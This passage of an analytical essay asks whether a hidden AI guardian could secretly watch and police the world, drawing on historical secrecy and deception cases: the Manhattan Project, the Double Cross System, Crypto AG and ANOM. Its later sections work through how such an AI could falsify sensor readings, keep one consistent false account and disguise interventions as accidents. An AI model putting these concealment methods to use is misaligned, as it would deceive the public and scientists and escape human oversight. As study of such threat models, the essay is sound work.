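- polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium and deuterium, or any of their compounds.

An editor who remembered the stories American newspapers had printed about uranium explosives before the country entered the war could see from the note that the government now took the subject seriously. The list did not point straight to one ingredient, because not everything on it mattered to a bomb. Nor did the note show that the United States was building a bomb, since officials might have wanted to avoid helping a German project or frightening people about one. The immediate cause of the note was news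 from Norway, where saboteurs had blown up a heavy-water plant that served the Germans, and the *New York Times* had explained what heavy water might do.

Price accepted a small disclosure to 13,000 publications to prevent a larger one to everybody. If one editor in 100 (an invented figure) guessed the reason for the note, 130 people might then have worked out the secret. His office did not put the editors under surveillance and could punish them only with an official rebuke. It relied on their willingness to help in a war.

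Most of them did help, but by September 1944 the project's staff had listed 77 violations. Price's small office could not read 13,000 publications before they went to press, so it usually learned of a mention only after somebody noticed it in print and passed it on. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press* first. The columnist John Raper wrote it after a holiday in New Mexico. It described a "forbidden city" called Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer was in charge and people had heard tremendous explosions. Raper didn't know what Oppenheimer was making, and the rumour he liked best was a beam that stopped aircraft engines.

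The head of security at Los Alamos thought nobody could have prevented the article, because Raper had probably just combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, had Raper investigated and considered getting him drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

### More than 1,500 leaks

Groves commissioned a secret official history of the project in late 1944, and the government has since released all 36 volumes. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* takes these totals from the volume on intelligence and security.

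| What the project's investigators dealt with | Number |
|---|---|
| General investigations of "subversive" activity | Over 1,000 |
| Cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people | Over 1,500 |
| Violations of the rules on classified material that led to corrective action | Over 1,200 |
| Suspected espionage | About 100 |
| Suspected sabotage | About 200 |

Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidental. An employee who caused one usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. Investigators still followed up every case, because a careless remark might be a sign of something worse.

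The project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. If all the leaks came from employees and occurred within about two years, there were about six a year for every 1,000 workers, more than a thousand times Grimes's lowest estimate. Yet none of these leaks made the bomb public. In Grimes's model, one leak is enough to expose a secret, but in a compartmentalized project most leaks can reveal only a fragment, which the person who hears it may not understand.

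Most of the project's surveillance targeted its own people and their contacts. When suspected espionage increased in 1943, Groves placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and checked personnel records. Members of permanent surveillance squads posed as tourists, electricians or gamblers, and used telephoto lenses and hidden recorders. One agent spent over two years as a hotel clerk, according to a page of the official history that the Federation of American Scientists reported on in 2014. Bodyguards went almost everywhere with Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The officer who recommended guards for Oppenheimer wanted them to monitor him as well as protect him.

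All this still missed the most damaging spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, and David Greenglass, an army sergeant, passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and the project's investigators learned of the espionage only after the war. Officials wrote in the history that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, points out that they were mistaken. People who keep a secret may not know that it has leaked, particularly when whoever discovered it also wants it kept secret.

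### Sermons and a science-fiction story

Some investigations reached people who had no connection with the project. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and said that God's power was infinitely greater. The sermons seemed unrelated, but investigators eventually traced them to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged the pamphlet harmless. They could hardly have known that without investigating, because one of the project's main laboratories was also in Chicago.

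The best-known case began with "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill in the March 1944 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. In the story, a secret agent has to destroy an atomic bomb belonging to the "Sixa" (Axis spelled backwards), and he explains at length how it works. Cartmill took the explanations from letters by his editor, John W. Campbell, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and followed everything in print about atomic energy. In August 1943, Campbell wrongly assured him that researchers already had several pounds of separated uranium-235.

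Arthur Riley, a counterintelligence agent, visited Campbell on 8 March. Riley then learned that Campbell had recently had lunch with Edgar Norton, who did classified research at Bell Labs, and Will Jenkins, another science-fiction writer. Agents interviewed both. Jenkins's daughter turned out to have supplied "atomic copper" to a "Lt. Azimoff" in Philadelphia. This was Isaac Asimov, a civilian chemist who later wrote *Second Foundation*. In California, another agent recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and got his letter carrier to question him about the story. Cartmill at first boasted that he had worked out the science himself, but in May he showed a third agent his letters from Campbell.

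The investigators had looked into at least half a dozen people because of one short story, besides everyone who had written to Cartmill. None of them had leaked anything. Lieutenant Colonel William Parsons, the project's head of security, accepted that the information might be public but objected to anyone gathering it in one place, and Campbell received a stern letter.

In all of these cases, the investigators arrived only after publication, whereas the guardian in the earlier interception example would have to watch every preacher and novelist in advance. The investigators could wait because a mention of uranium in a magazine did not prove that the United States was building a bomb. But each time, they had to look closely at innocent people to find out whether someone had leaked the secret.

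Some outsiders had worked out the secret, or claimed to have. Seven Indian scientists visited the United States in early 1945 and asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When security officers asked who had told them about it, the scientists resented the questions and replied that any technical person could have deduced it.

### Flerov and the missing papers

The outsider who mattered most was Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist beyond the reach of American security officers. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause. While serving in the armed forces during the war, he noticed that papers on nuclear physics had suddenly stopped appearing in foreign journals, and he concluded that Western physicists had begun secret work on a weapon.

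According to *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Age"), a history based on the archives of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Flerov got leave to speak to his old colleagues in late 1941, but they responded cautiously. In the spring and summer of 1942 he wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of applying science to the war, to Stalin's secretary and to Stalin himself. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning to Stalin that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter.

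Moscow had other sources. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy whether anyone could make practical use of nuclear energy, and in August it sent Kaftanov material of its own. Kaftanov later recalled that Flerov's letter and the intelligence together prompted him to propose a research centre on atomic weapons. On 28 September Stalin signed an order to restart work on uranium. Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, wrote in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944) that agents had also sent important information about the start of the American work in 1942 and 1943. The Soviet Union would probably have found out without Flerov, though perhaps later, and its spies could tell it far more than he could infer from papers missing from a journal.

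Others besides Flerov noticed the gap. The chemist Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Academy's uranium commission, replied to the question from military intelligence that Western publications had almost stopped over the past year. He wrote that this was the only reason to suspect important secret work. In August 1941 the *New York Times* reported a complaint from the president of the National Association of Science Writers that no scientist dared discuss his work on uranium-235. In *The Last Secret*, a 1944 thriller by Albert Leffingwell, a physicist cites a similar newspaper story to explain what the government is doing. The Office of Censorship asked the publisher to be more careful, but the publisher sold the reprint rights twice more before the war ended.

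### How much a silence reveals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist in Flerov's position starts by thinking there is a 10% chance of a secret Western project. If there is one, he thinks it 90% likely that the papers will have stopped. If there isn't, he thinks it only 5% likely that they will have stopped for some other reason. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause once its effect has appeared, then gives

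P(project | silence) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%

The silence has raised his estimate from 10% to about 67%. Under the same assumptions, finding the usual number of fission papers would have lowered it to about 1%.

The result depends heavily on what he believes beforehand and on how else he can explain the silence.

| Situation | Chance of a project before looking | Chance of silence if there is a project | Chance of silence if there isn't | Chance of a project after finding silence |
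|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| War has disrupted all of physics | 10% | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| The reader thinks a project very unlikely | 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| The project keeps some papers coming | 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% |

A gap in one subject therefore reveals much more than a general shortage of papers. If journals are still printing work on magnetism and cosmic rays, war alone is a poor explanation for the missing papers on uranium. The bottom row shows what a project could gain by letting its scientists publish harmless work on the sensitive subject. The project could also fill the gap with false material.

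The main evidence that silence can go unnoticed comes from German physicists. They had worked on fission from the beginning and had every reason to follow the same journals, but they do not seem to have drawn Flerov's conclusion. When news of Hiroshima arrived in August 1945, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and several of them at first thought the news was propaganda. They had not expected anyone to build a bomb during the war, so they were close to the third row of the table. American officials also found no German espionage against the project, which may mean that Germany wasn't looking very hard.

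Khlopin understood that the silence might mean secret work, but he still replied to military intelligence that nuclear weapons were very unlikely during the war. The missing papers could show him that Western physicists took the subject seriously, but not that they would succeed.

### Secrets that left no record

Flerov's story may also be famous because he was right. Other people have presumably noticed gaps in journals and wrongly suspected a secret project, but historians have little reason to write about them. Flerov's could be the one correct alarm out of 100, so his story doesn't show how often such alarms are right.

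The record of secrets has the opposite gap. Suppose governments ran 100 large secret programmes and 80 never came to light. Historians would know about only the other 20, and might conclude that large secrets always come out. Hagen made a similar objection to Grimes's three conspiracies. Leaving out the 80 would also distort any estimate of how much surveillance secrecy requires, but nobody can tell in which direction. Some might have lasted because their keepers watched everyone nearby, and others because there was almost nothing for an outsider to notice.

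The Manhattan Project is on the public record mainly because the government chose to disclose it. Officials published a technical history within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project had to stay secret from the public for only about three years, and it did, with a good deal of luck, but it might not have stayed secret for thirty.

### A guardian with no employees

An AI that needed no human staff would avoid most of the Manhattan Project's security work, because it would have no scientists to follow, no workers to reprimand and no spies like Fuchs. It would still have to keep the secret from outsiders, but they seem to have been a small part of the project's security problem. For instance, project staff listed 77 press violations and more than 1,500 leaks of all kinds. The first number is about 5% of the second, although the two counts may overlap and neither includes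 people who guessed the secret and said nothing.

A hidden guardian also could not use several of the project's methods. According to the official history, people protected information largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, but nobody can be loyal to a guardian they have never heard of. Nor could it send 13,000 publications a list of forbidden words under its own name. It might persuade a government to send one for another reason, such as stopping the spread of recipes for germs, but readers could still ask why certain subjects were on the list.

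A hidden guardian would have the same trouble with silence, perhaps on a larger scale. If it stopped every line of research that could lead to a rival AI or an engineered plague, specialists might notice promising work disappearing from the literature, as Flerov did. To avoid this, it could let the harmless parts continue, or make each line of research end in a convincing failure. Groves could not stop Flerov's letters, but a guardian already reading Flerov's mail could have.

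## How the Double Cross System controlled what Germany could find out

A hidden guardian could control what scientists find out by watching the sources they learn from and keeping anything dangerous out of them. It could then leave most scientists alone instead of reading everyone's mail. British intelligence did something like this to Germany during the Second World War. MI5, Britain's security service, ran the Double Cross System, in which German spies who had been captured or had volunteered to work for Britain kept reporting to Germany under British control. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, decided which truths the spies could tell.

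Masterman (1972) claims in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Masterman, an Oxford historian who chaired the committee, wrote the book as a secret report in the summer of 1945, and the government let him publish it 27 years later. He was judging his own work, but according to the book's foreword, the Allies checked German intelligence records after the war and found nothing that cast doubt on the claim.

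The claim covers only spies, and only the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the return of British armies there in 1944. Germany had five other sources: aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and knowledge from before 1940 that it could check against British newspapers. MI5 did not control these, so the spies' reports had to agree with them.

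### Catching nearly every agent

The system began with Arthur Owens, an electrical engineer codenamed Snow, who had worked for both sides before the war. The police detained him in September 1939, and he radioed Hamburg from a cell in Wandsworth Prison on the transmitter the Germans had given him. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, trusted him enough to send him later agents who needed help. It also used information from him to make their identity papers, so MI5 knew what to look for.

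A single uncaught spy could have ruined this. If three controlled agents reported a division in Scotland and an uncaught spy reported it in Kent, the Germans might have begun to doubt all three. So MI5 had to catch almost every spy. The sources count the spies in several ways. The table draws on Masterman and three later accounts: Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, a US Air Force staff college paper; Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, a history on the agency's website; and a HistoryNet article on the codebreakers' part in the system.

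| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who landed in the UK from September to November 1940 | Over 25 | Masterman |
| Agents whom Germany sent ahead of its planned invasion | 21 | Tavares |
| Agents whom Germany sent during 1941 | 23 | HistoryNet |
| German agents whom MI5 turned into double agents | 120 | Andrew |
| Double agents whom the British actually ran | A little over 30 | HistoryNet |

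The 21 and the "over 25" are probably mostly the same people. The 120 seems to be a count of files. Masterman says that MI5 had personal files on about 120 double agents, but that many of the cases never developed and some of the agents worked outside Britain.

Deciphered German messages led directly to the capture of 7 of the 23 agents who came in 1941. The rest were caught in other ways or gave themselves up. *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude* (Maxmin, 2016), an undergraduate thesis, argues that several of the best double agents surrendered at once because they hated fascism, so MI5 cannot take all the credit for finding them. A hidden guardian would get no such volunteers, because nobody would know it existed.

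Of the 21 pre-invasion agents, 20 surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself. He was almost certainly the man Masterman calls Ter Braak, who took lodgings in Cambridge in November 1940. His identity card contained five gross errors, but the authorities learned about him only when his body was found in a half-built air-raid shelter the following April. He had apparently run out of money without ever managing to contact Germany, so MI5 suffered no consequences from missing him for five months.

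MI5 could easily have missed more agents. With an independent 95% chance of catching each of the 23 who came in 1941, it would have had a 31% chance of catching them all. It would have needed a 99.5% chance with each one to have a 90% chance of catching them all.

### Spending the truth

An agent who sent only lies would soon have lost the Germans' trust, so MI5 had to give away a lot of accurate information. Preparing a typical report took several steps.

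1. The Germans asked an agent about, say, the airfield at Northolt.
2. The agent, or somebody standing in for him, went there and noted what a real spy could have seen without getting caught.
3. His case officer, the MI5 officer responsible for him, helped him turn the notes into messages.
4. The Air Ministry crossed out whatever was too valuable to give away, which might be three-quarters of it.
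5. MI5 invented something to fill the gaps and had the ministry approve that too.
6. After the message went out, MI5 indexed it, so that the agent would not contradict it months later.

Much of the work went into the last step. Masterman points out that a lone spy is unlikely to forget what he has reported, but an organisation writing his reports for him easily could. The file on Snow ran to 35 volumes, and the Twenty Committee met 226 times. An agent codenamed Tate was in radio contact with Hamburg from October 1940 until the day before the city fell in May 1945, and everything he said had to be consistent.

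Holding back too much was also dangerous. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes how American officers used the British method in France after the Normandy landings. Their first agent there, Juan Frutos, lived in the port of Cherbourg, where troops came ashore in plain sight. The committee that approved his messages would not let him report most of this, so he had to keep finding excuses for leaving it out. By October 1944 his messages were getting so long and evasive that they alarmed his case officers, though the Germans still praised him.

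The best lies used facts the Germans could check. Early in 1945 the Royal Navy wanted to keep German submarines away from the coast but was short of mines. Tate told Hamburg that a friend on a minelaying ship had described large new minefields, which didn't exist. To make the friend believable, Tate also reported the loss of submarines that the British had sunk by other means, before the Germans knew the details. Red Cross lists of captured survivors later confirmed the losses. Then a submarine happened to hit a real mine in roughly the right area, and Germany closed 3,600 square miles of sea to its own submarines.

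### Reading what the Germans believed

The British also needed to know whether the Germans believed the reports. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park began to read the Abwehr's simpler ciphers in 1940. By the end of 1941 one of them, Dilly Knox, had worked out the wiring of the Abwehr's Enigma cipher machine without ever seeing one. His section then deciphered 140,000 of its messages. Tavares describes a "closed loop" in which the British sent a false report, read what German officers told each other about it, and changed the stories that weren't working. The agents' reports also helped the codebreakers. Abwehr stations often passed them on to Berlin in the Enigma cipher, and because MI5 already knew what they said, the codebreakers could match the text with the cipher.

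Without the decrypts, the British were poor judges of what Germany would believe. They once had an agent make crude mistakes on purpose, hoping the Germans would see through him, conclude that British deception was clumsy, and trust the other agents more, but the Germans went on trusting him. Other agents repeatedly warned of an invasion of Norway that never came, and each time the Germans decided that the British had changed their plans or fooled an honest spy. Masterman thinks the Germans kept trusting these agents partly because an Abwehr officer's prestige, and perhaps his income, depended on the agents he had recruited.

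The British suspected in early 1941 that they controlled every German spy in the country, but they were not convinced until July 1942. Until then they kept the agents' lies small, in case a spy they didn't know about could contradict them. Masterman later thought they had wasted opportunities.

### Garbo and the Normandy landings

Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who wanted to spy for Britain, was the system's most successful agent. The British turned him away, so he offered to spy for the Abwehr and promised to go to England. But he went to Lisbon and made up his reports with the help of a tourist guide and library books, telling the Germans, for example, that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine.

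In February 1942 British officers reading Abwehr messages were puzzled to find a spy, apparently in Britain, whose reports were nearly all wrong. The spy was Pujol, who had told a British officer in Spain the whole story a few months earlier, but nobody had believed him. In April the codebreakers read his report of an imaginary convoy from Liverpool to Malta, then German orders to intercept it. The British smuggled him into England that month and code-named him Garbo.

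Garbo and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of sub-agents. Tavares counts 27, Andrew 28 and HistoryNet 30. They included a Venezuelan businessman in Glasgow and an Indian poet in Brighton. When a report turned out to be false, Garbo could blame the sub-agent who had supposedly supplied it. MI5 could also invent a fatal illness for any sub-agent who became a nuisance.

In 1944 the Allies used the system to hide their plan to land in Normandy. They wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further east, in the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. In the early hours of 6 June, Garbo sent a warning of the invasion, too late to help the defenders but early enough to impress Berlin. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a feint and the real attack would come in the Pas-de-Calais. According to HistoryNet, the Germans then ordered two armoured divisions to Calais,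 turned back an infantry division bound for Normandy, and held seven divisions out of the battle for two weeks. MI5 told Churchill much the same. Germany awarded Garbo the Iron Cross.

Historians disagree about how much difference this made. According to Maxmin, Michael Howard, Ben Macintyre and Michael Donovan think the deception was vital to the invasion, while Mary Kathryn Barbier thinks the Allies would have succeeded without it. She argues that the Germans already expected a landing in the Pas-de-Calais, that their generals were divided over where to put their reserves, and that Allied aircraft would have prevented an effective counterattack. A HistoryNet column supports her view and concludes that Garbo at best reinforced what the Germans already believed. But reinforcing their belief in a Pas-de-Calais landing was the planners' aim, according to English Heritage's *D-Day Deception*.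 The Germans seem to have believed Garbo, even if their divisions could not have reached Normandy in time.

For a hidden guardian, the belief matters more than the divisions. The guardian would have an easier job than Garbo in one way, because nearly everyone already thinks there is no guardian. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one exists, then finds evidence that is 100 times likelier if it does than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, she should still put the chance at about 1%. A few false but ordinary explanations might be enough to satisfy her. But Garbo only had to deceive the Germans for a few weeks after the landings, while the scientist can keep collecting evidence for the rest of her career.

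### Fewer people, watched much more closely

The Double Cross System saved MI5 a great deal of surveillance. Thousands of people in Britain knew something that would have helped Germany, and MI5 could not have followed them all. Instead, it controlled a few dozen agents and read the messages of the German officers who judged their reports. The controlled agents also discouraged Germany from sending new ones, because the Abwehr thought it had enough. Cowden reports the same effect on the Continent, where by the spring of 1945 American officers were running 15 agents besides Frutos, most of them in France and two in Germany.

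MI5 watched its agents closely. Masterman says that one captured parachutist might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards, an officer with a car and a housekeeper. In January 1941 an agent codenamed Summer was left with only one guard. He half-strangled the man and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe, hoping to paddle to Europe. The motorcycle broke down and he was back in custody within hours, but Masterman thought a successful escape would have wrecked the whole system. After that, MI5 made a case officer responsible for following each agent's moods from morning until night. MI5's imaginary agents took much less work because nobody had to guard them.

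This close control worked partly because wartime Britain was already checking on everybody. People carried identity cards, censors opened mail, and the public was suspicious of strangers who asked about military matters. From June 1940 travellers could reach Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal, which made them fairly easy to screen. Masterman thought catching spies was comparatively easy in wartime but extremely difficult in peacetime. To control a few channels in a free society, a guardian would first have to close or watch the others.

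Even in wartime, MI5 controlled only Germany's spies. Anthony Blunt, who joined MI5 in June 1940, gave Moscow an enormous amount of secret information. According to Andrew, it seemed too good to be true, and in 1943 Soviet intelligence decided that Blunt and his fellow spies must be part of a double cross. It did not accept their reports as genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings. People who suspect that somebody is controlling their sources may therefore reject true reports as well as false ones. Such suspicion could protect a hidden guardian for a while, if the public dismissed real evidence of it as a trick, but it could also lead scientists to make their own measurements.

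### Controlling what scientists measure

Germany relied on agents because its officers could not visit Britain and look for themselves. But they could send aircraft to take photographs, so the Twenty Committee had to be careful about any claim a photograph might disprove. In science, by contrast, millions of observers can look for themselves and repeat one another's measurements.

Suppose a guardian uses 1% of a region's electricity and falsifies the grid company's records to hide it. A researcher who estimates the region's consumption from one sensor of her own, with a typical error of 5%, won't notice the missing 1%. But if she averages n independent readings, the typical error falls to 5%/√n. With 100 sensors it is 0.5%, and the missing electricity begins to show. With 2,500 it is 0.1%, a tenth of the missing amount. To stay hidden, the guardian then has to find out that the sensors exist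 and falsify their readings too.

A superintelligence could manage far more channels than MI5 did. Among 30 agents there are 435 pairs who might contradict each other, and among a million observers there are about 500 billion. MI5's officers could not have checked that many, but a superintelligence could avoid comparing every pair by keeping one detailed false account of the world and making every altered reading agree with it. Thousands of scientists may also use data from one satellite, or instruments that run the same software, so a single change could mislead them all.

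A hidden guardian would still need to know what people were going to measure next, or somebody might take a measurement that its false account didn't cover. The Abwehr sent its agents long lists of questions, and MI5 controlled those agents and could see what the Germans wanted to find out. Scientists don't send their questions to a guardian, so it would have to find them in grant applications, equipment orders and laboratory notes.

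The guardian would also need to know who had stopped believing the account. This was easier for the British, who had to follow the opinions of only a small number of German officers, because only those officers could move divisions. A clerk in Hamburg who doubted Garbo would hardly have mattered unless he convinced his superiors. In science, by contrast, anybody with good evidence can start an investigation, as Flerov did when he noticed that papers on fission were missing.

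A guardian could learn what most researchers believed by reading the messages of a small sample, but it could not find the few doubters this way. Suppose 10 researchers out of 10,000 have begun to suspect something. If the guardian reads the messages of 1,000 at random, it will find one of the ten on average. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, it has to read the messages of about 99% of the researchers. Controlling what researchers learned might reduce the number of doubters, but the guardian would still have to watch nearly everyone to identify them.

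## Whether global preventive policing could be run in secret

MI5's controlled agents only had to mislead Germany. A hidden guardian would also have to stop people who were preparing a catastrophe, without anyone asking who had stopped them. It would have to collect information and act on it in secret, across the world, for decades. Governments have secretly collected information on a very large scale, but they have found secret action harder, and nobody is known to have done both worldwide for decades.

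### Crypto AG

For almost half a century, the CIA secretly owned half and later all of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, draws on a classified CIA history of the operation. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The CIA became sole owner in June 1994, according to Crypto Museum, and sold off the company's assets in 2018.

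The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. A rigged machine appeared to produce an endless random stream of characters, but the stream repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines carried about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

The secret nearly came out several times.

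| Year | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | An engineer, Peter Frutiger, fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian messages | The chief executive fired him, which angered the CIA because he had worked out the secret |
| After 1978 | Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it could not break it, and 50 machines came off the production line with it | The company sold the 50 machines to banks |
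| 1982 | Argentina suspected that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War | The company's scientific adviser, secretly working with the CIA, blamed a different device, and Argentina kept buying |
| 1986 | President Ronald Reagan described Libyan messages in a speech justifying air strikes | Iran, which used the same machines, grew suspicious but waited six years to act |
| 1992 | Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the rigging | The BND secretly paid $1 million for his release, and at least six countries later cancelled or suspended contracts |

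Iran resumed buying the machines almost immediately. The owners had prepared for suspicion by requiring any weakness to pass the usual statistical tests and, if somebody found it anyway, to look like a programming or human error.

That helped to defeat the Swiss police. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, the company's former head of research told the police in 1977 who owned it and what the owners were doing. Army experts took until 1982 to get a suitable machine, and then could neither prove tampering nor rule it out. In 1994 the police questioned Buehler and 20 others, but only two could describe any tampering. The police traced the ownership to a foundation in Liechtenstein but got no further. Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known who the owners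 were since the autumn of 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company, because it wanted to read the messages too.

Crypto AG is good evidence that secret collection can survive for decades, even after several people have worked it out and the press has reported their suspicions. But the Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought from it. The CIA could accept that gap, but a guardian could not ignore the most distrustful people, since some of them might be making a plague.

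### American telephone records

The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records covered far more people. From late 2001, the agency gathered records of a large share of calls in the United States. The records showed which numbers were connected, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. From 2006, a secret court ordered telephone companies to supply the records. *USA Today* described the database in May 2006, but the programme stayed officially secret until June 2013, when the press published a court order that Edward Snowden had leaked.

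Analysts could search only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism, but each search could extend to numbers up to three contacts away. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calculated in January 2014 that if each number had 75 new contacts, one search would reach over 420,000 numbers. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

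The closest case was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom a jury convicted in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. His lawyers did not learn that the records had played a part until after Snowden's leak, when an FBI official cited the case to defend the programme. The government had searched the records for fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. Because the programme led to so few visible actions, outsiders had little to notice.

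### Arrests, attacks and second explanations

Reagan's speech shows how using a secret source can expose it. Miller suggests that the United States may sometimes have chosen not to act against atrocities to protect its access to Crypto messages, much as Tegmark's protector god holds back from rescuing people to stay hidden.

The FBI faced a similar choice when it secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone network whose devices criminals sold to one another. *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, gives the official figures. Distributors placed more than 12,000 devices in 100 countries, and agents catalogued more than 27 million messages. On 7 June 2021, more than 10,000 officers took part in a worldwide operation that led to over 500 arrests, and the total eventually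 reached about 1,200.

Those arrests revealed the phones' true purpose to every remaining user, but the FBI may have lost little as a result. The Record's *FBI and Australian police ran an encrypted chat platform to catch criminal* (2021) notes that the warrant for the interception expired that day, and that some criminals seem to have noticed in March that the app was leaking their messages. Corder, Perry and Spagat quote FBI documents that give one aim as to "shake the confidence in this entire industry", which required making the operation public.

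Police had also acted on the messages before the network closed. Courthouse News reported at least 800 arrests, at least 500 of them in the 24 hours after the closure, so about 300 had apparently come earlier. The U.S. Attorney's Office says investigators prevented over 150 threats to life, presumably many of them while the phones were still working. ANOM shows that police can act repeatedly on a secret source for a while, but not that they could have arrested hundreds of people in a day and kept the source secret.

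The prosecutions put other secrets at risk. A third country had collected the messages for the FBI, and defence lawyers demanded its name so they could check whether the collection was legal. The FBI refused to name the country, but 404 Media's *Revealed* identified it as Lithuania.

American investigators sometimes avoid such questions through parallel construction, which means building a second account of how they found their evidence. Reuters described the method in an August 2013 report on a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration.

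1. An intercepted call, for example, reveals that a truck carrying drugs will stop at a certain place.
2. The unit tells agents where to look, and tells them not to mention the tip in court.
3. Local police find a reason to stop the truck, such as a traffic violation, and search it with a dog.
4. The agents' reports begin with the traffic stop.

The violation and the drugs are both real, so the story passes most checks. But Reuters also reported that an agent told a Florida prosecutor a case had begun with an informant. The prosecutor kept asking and learned that it had begun with an NSA intercept.

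During the Second World War, the British read Axis messages about convoys crossing the Mediterranean, but sinking the ships without explanation might have led the enemy to suspect that its ciphers had been broken. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, explained the procedure in a 1993 lecture. Before an attack, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight the convoy and send a signal that the enemy would intercept. The crew did not know they had been put there on purpose. The enemy concluded that Malta had a huge reconnaissance force, but it had only three aircraft.

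Bad luck could spoil such precautions. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty spared two so that the losses would not look too complete, but British warships came across both by chance, and Germany lost them too. The Germans investigated and decided that their ciphers were safe.

Using ordinary searches to hide how a guardian found something requires extra surveillance, because people have to carry out those searches even though the guardian already knows what is there. A guardian might attribute its discoveries to random laboratory inspections, but inspectors who always chose the right laboratory would attract attention. If inspectors normally find something on one visit in 50, for example, 100 planned discoveries would need about 5,000 inspections to look ordinary.

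### A thousand innocent explanations

Every disguised intervention needs a plausible innocent cause, such as a traffic stop, a lucky flight or a stroke. If somebody has a chance s of seeing through each disguise, and the chances are independent, then the chance that all n disguises hold is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1 in 1,000, a thousand interventions have only about a 37% chance of all escaping notice, and a guardian might need several thousand. The ANOM operation prevented 150 threats to life in about 20 months, on a network of only about 12,000 devices. At that rate, 90 a year, a guardian that ran for 48 years, as long as the CIA owned Crypto AG, would intervene 4,320 times. Bostrom's figure of one dangerous person in a million would mean 8,000 interventions, even if each person needed stopping only once.

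| Interventions | Chance that all stay disguised if s is 1 in 1,000 | Chance that all stay disguised if s is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 4,320 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 8,000 | 0.03% | 92% |

Assuming independence favours the guardian, because disguises that look innocent one at a time can form a pattern together. Suppose laboratories of a certain kind normally have 10 serious fires a year in total, and the guardian causes 5 more to destroy dangerous work. Chance alone would produce 15 or more fires in about 8% of years, so one such year is weak evidence of interference. Over ten years, however, there would be 150 fires instead of 100, and chance alone would produce that many in only about one decade in 500,000.

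The guardian could spread the damage over five kinds of accident, each normally happening 10 times a year, and add one of each a year. After ten years, each kind would have happened about 110 times instead of 100, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 17% of the time. But an insurer might well add the five kinds together and find about 550 accidents instead of 500, a total that chance alone would match or exceed about 1.4% of the time.

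The people the guardian stops could also be linked by the evidence they leave behind. If five strangers die of strokes in different cities, nobody will connect the deaths, but a detective might if each had a half-built weapon in the garage. The guardian would then have to remove the weapons too, and keep watching the detectives and relatives until they stopped asking questions.

### Bostrom's system without the tags

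The high-tech panopticon was an open system, and several of its parts work only because people know about them.

| Part of the open system | What people have to know | Possible hidden replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A tag worn around the neck | That they must wear it | Compromised phones, household devices and street cameras, or tiny planted sensors |
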